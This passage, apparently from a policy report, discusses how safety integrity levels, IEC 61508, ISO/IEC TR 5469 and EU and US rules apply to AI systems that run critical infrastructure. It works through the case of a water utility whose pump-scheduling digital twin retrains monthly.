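| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 3,400 years |
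| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 34,000 years |

An agent can cause a safety device to miss its SIL without altering the device, by making the plant need it more often. The float switch that jams once in ten years, with an annual test, is out of action about 5% of the time, which falls within SIL 1 if the tank needs it no more than once a year. If an agent starts driving the tank to its limit every month, the hourly column applies instead. One jam in ten years is about 1.1 per 100,000 hours, which just misses SIL 1.

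To certify hardware, engineers calculate its failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts rather than running the system for 340 years. Software doesn't wear out, and it fails the same way whenever the same conditions recur, so the standard controls how it is developed. Developers must write down each requirement, trace it to the code that fulfils it, and review and test that code, using stricter methods at higher levels.

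A learned component fits this process poorly. A neural network has no line of code for "never exceed 4.5 m", only weights that jointly produce a command. Its requirements lie partly in the training data, which may include no examples of an overflow. At SIL 2 and above, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself while running. Retraining makes certification harder still, because a month without failure shows only that a version's failure rate is below one per 243 hours, and that limit is about 400 times the highest rate SIL 1 allows.

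Newer work aims to accommodate AI instead of excluding it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review the first class under existing safety standards. An example is a very simple model whose behaviour they can check completely. Existing standards aren't enough for the second class, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give adequate assurance. No such methods are known for the third class.

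The report also sorts systems by what the AI does. The AI may make decisions inside a safety function, run diagnostics for one, or help engineers develop one. It may also sit outside the safety function and still affect it, for instance by causing the plant to need that function more often, as the agent did with the float switch. This is more useful than dividing software into safety and non-safety, because engineers then have to look at the pump scheduler as well as the switch. The report gives only guidance, but the standards bodies have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to contain requirements.

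CISA and its partners found in December 2025 that international AI standards still mostly covered office computing, and warned that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of industrial plants. The AI itself is therefore hard to certify now. Most operators will have to certify the protection around it instead, and not count the AI as a safety measure.

### Safeguards first or adoption first

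*Load-Bearing*, the Carnegie Endowment's resilience agenda of December 2026, argues that operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. Pendleton and colleagues compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still haven't solved. They want governments and companies to start applying established ways of reducing the risk of new technology in critical systems now, before reversing course becomes too expensive. The attacks on American waterworks support the comparison, since the attackers exploited old internet connections of this kind.

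They also think current investment in AI is large enough to pay for these measures. That may be true of AI companies and the largest utilities, but a small waterworks gets little of that money and would need outside help.

One argument for moving faster is demand. Sheh and Stanley expect AI to be used increasingly in infrastructure because the country needs more capacity, efficiency and reliability from its infrastructure, and they want their profile to give operators "increased confidence to deploy AI agents and tools". Another argument is that a utility that delays a system like the AI cooling controllers for five years gives up five years of energy savings.

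The other argument for using AI is security. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, warns that attackers are using AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration include measures to bring AI-enabled defences into operational technology. This is a good reason to use AI to detect intruders, but it does little to justify using AI to set pump schedules, because that would give the same attackers another system to take over.

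Some in the industry want monitoring to come first. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, accepts that AI promises large gains in efficiency but argues that companies are adopting it faster than they can monitor their plants. He runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The advice is still sound for a digital twin, because an operator who can't see which commands reached the equipment can't tell whether the twin or an intruder sent them.

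### A water utility whose twin retrains monthly

Suppose a utility lets its digital twin schedule all its pumps without human approval. The twin retrains on the first of each month, using the previous month's records. The local controllers and float switches stay in place, and the twin can't change them.

In the EU, the outcome depends on details that have little to do with how capable the twin is.

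| Situation | Likely status under the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| The government has not designated the utility a critical entity | Not high-risk as infrastructure AI |
| The utility is a critical entity, and the twin only saves electricity | Not high-risk, because separate devices provide the protection |
| The twin also detects pressure surges and stops pumps to protect the pipes | High-risk |
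| The utility removes the float switches and relies on the twin to prevent overflows | High-risk |

The draft thus gives the utility a legal as well as an engineering reason to keep its float switches. But the second row includes a twin that could empty every tank in the city by mistake. Emptying a tank doesn't damage it, so the draft's focus on physical integrity doesn't capture the harm very well.

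Suppose the twin protects the pipes and is high-risk. If the utility installs it in 2028, the provider can describe the monthly retraining in the initial assessment, with limits on what may change and the tests each version must pass. Retraining within that plan needs no new assessment, but extending the twin's control to the treatment chemicals probably requires one. If the utility makes such a change itself, it becomes the provider under the Act and takes on the provider's heavier duties.

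If the utility installs the same twin in 2027, it is less clear whether the duties apply. They don't apply until the twin's design changes significantly, which the Act's introductory text equates with a substantial modification. But nobody will have carried out an initial assessment, so there is no approved plan to show that the monthly changes were foreseen. The utility could argue that retraining changes the twin's parameters and not its design. That is reasonable if retraining only updates the figure for a pump's efficiency, but less so if a neural network starts to run the pumps in a completely different way. A utility that counts as a public authority would have to comply by August 2030 anyway.

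In the United States, no federal rule appears to forbid the arrangement. If the utility serves more than 3,300 people, it would have to include the twin in its risk assessment and emergency plan. State rules on certified operators would still apply.

Following the December 2025 guidance would take more work. The utility would test each month's version away from the live plant before installing it, log the twin's decisions under a separate identity, and define when the local controllers take over. It would also need to justify running the pumps without a person in the loop, since the agencies advise limiting that. If a language-model agent set the schedules, the May 2026 advice to use such agents for low-risk tasks would also apply, and managing a city's water supply is hard to describe as low-risk.

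Under IEC 61508, the utility would claim no safety credit for the twin and rely on the float switches. It would then have to count how often the twin drives a tank to its limit, and restart the count each month because each month's new version may run the tanks closer to the top than the last.
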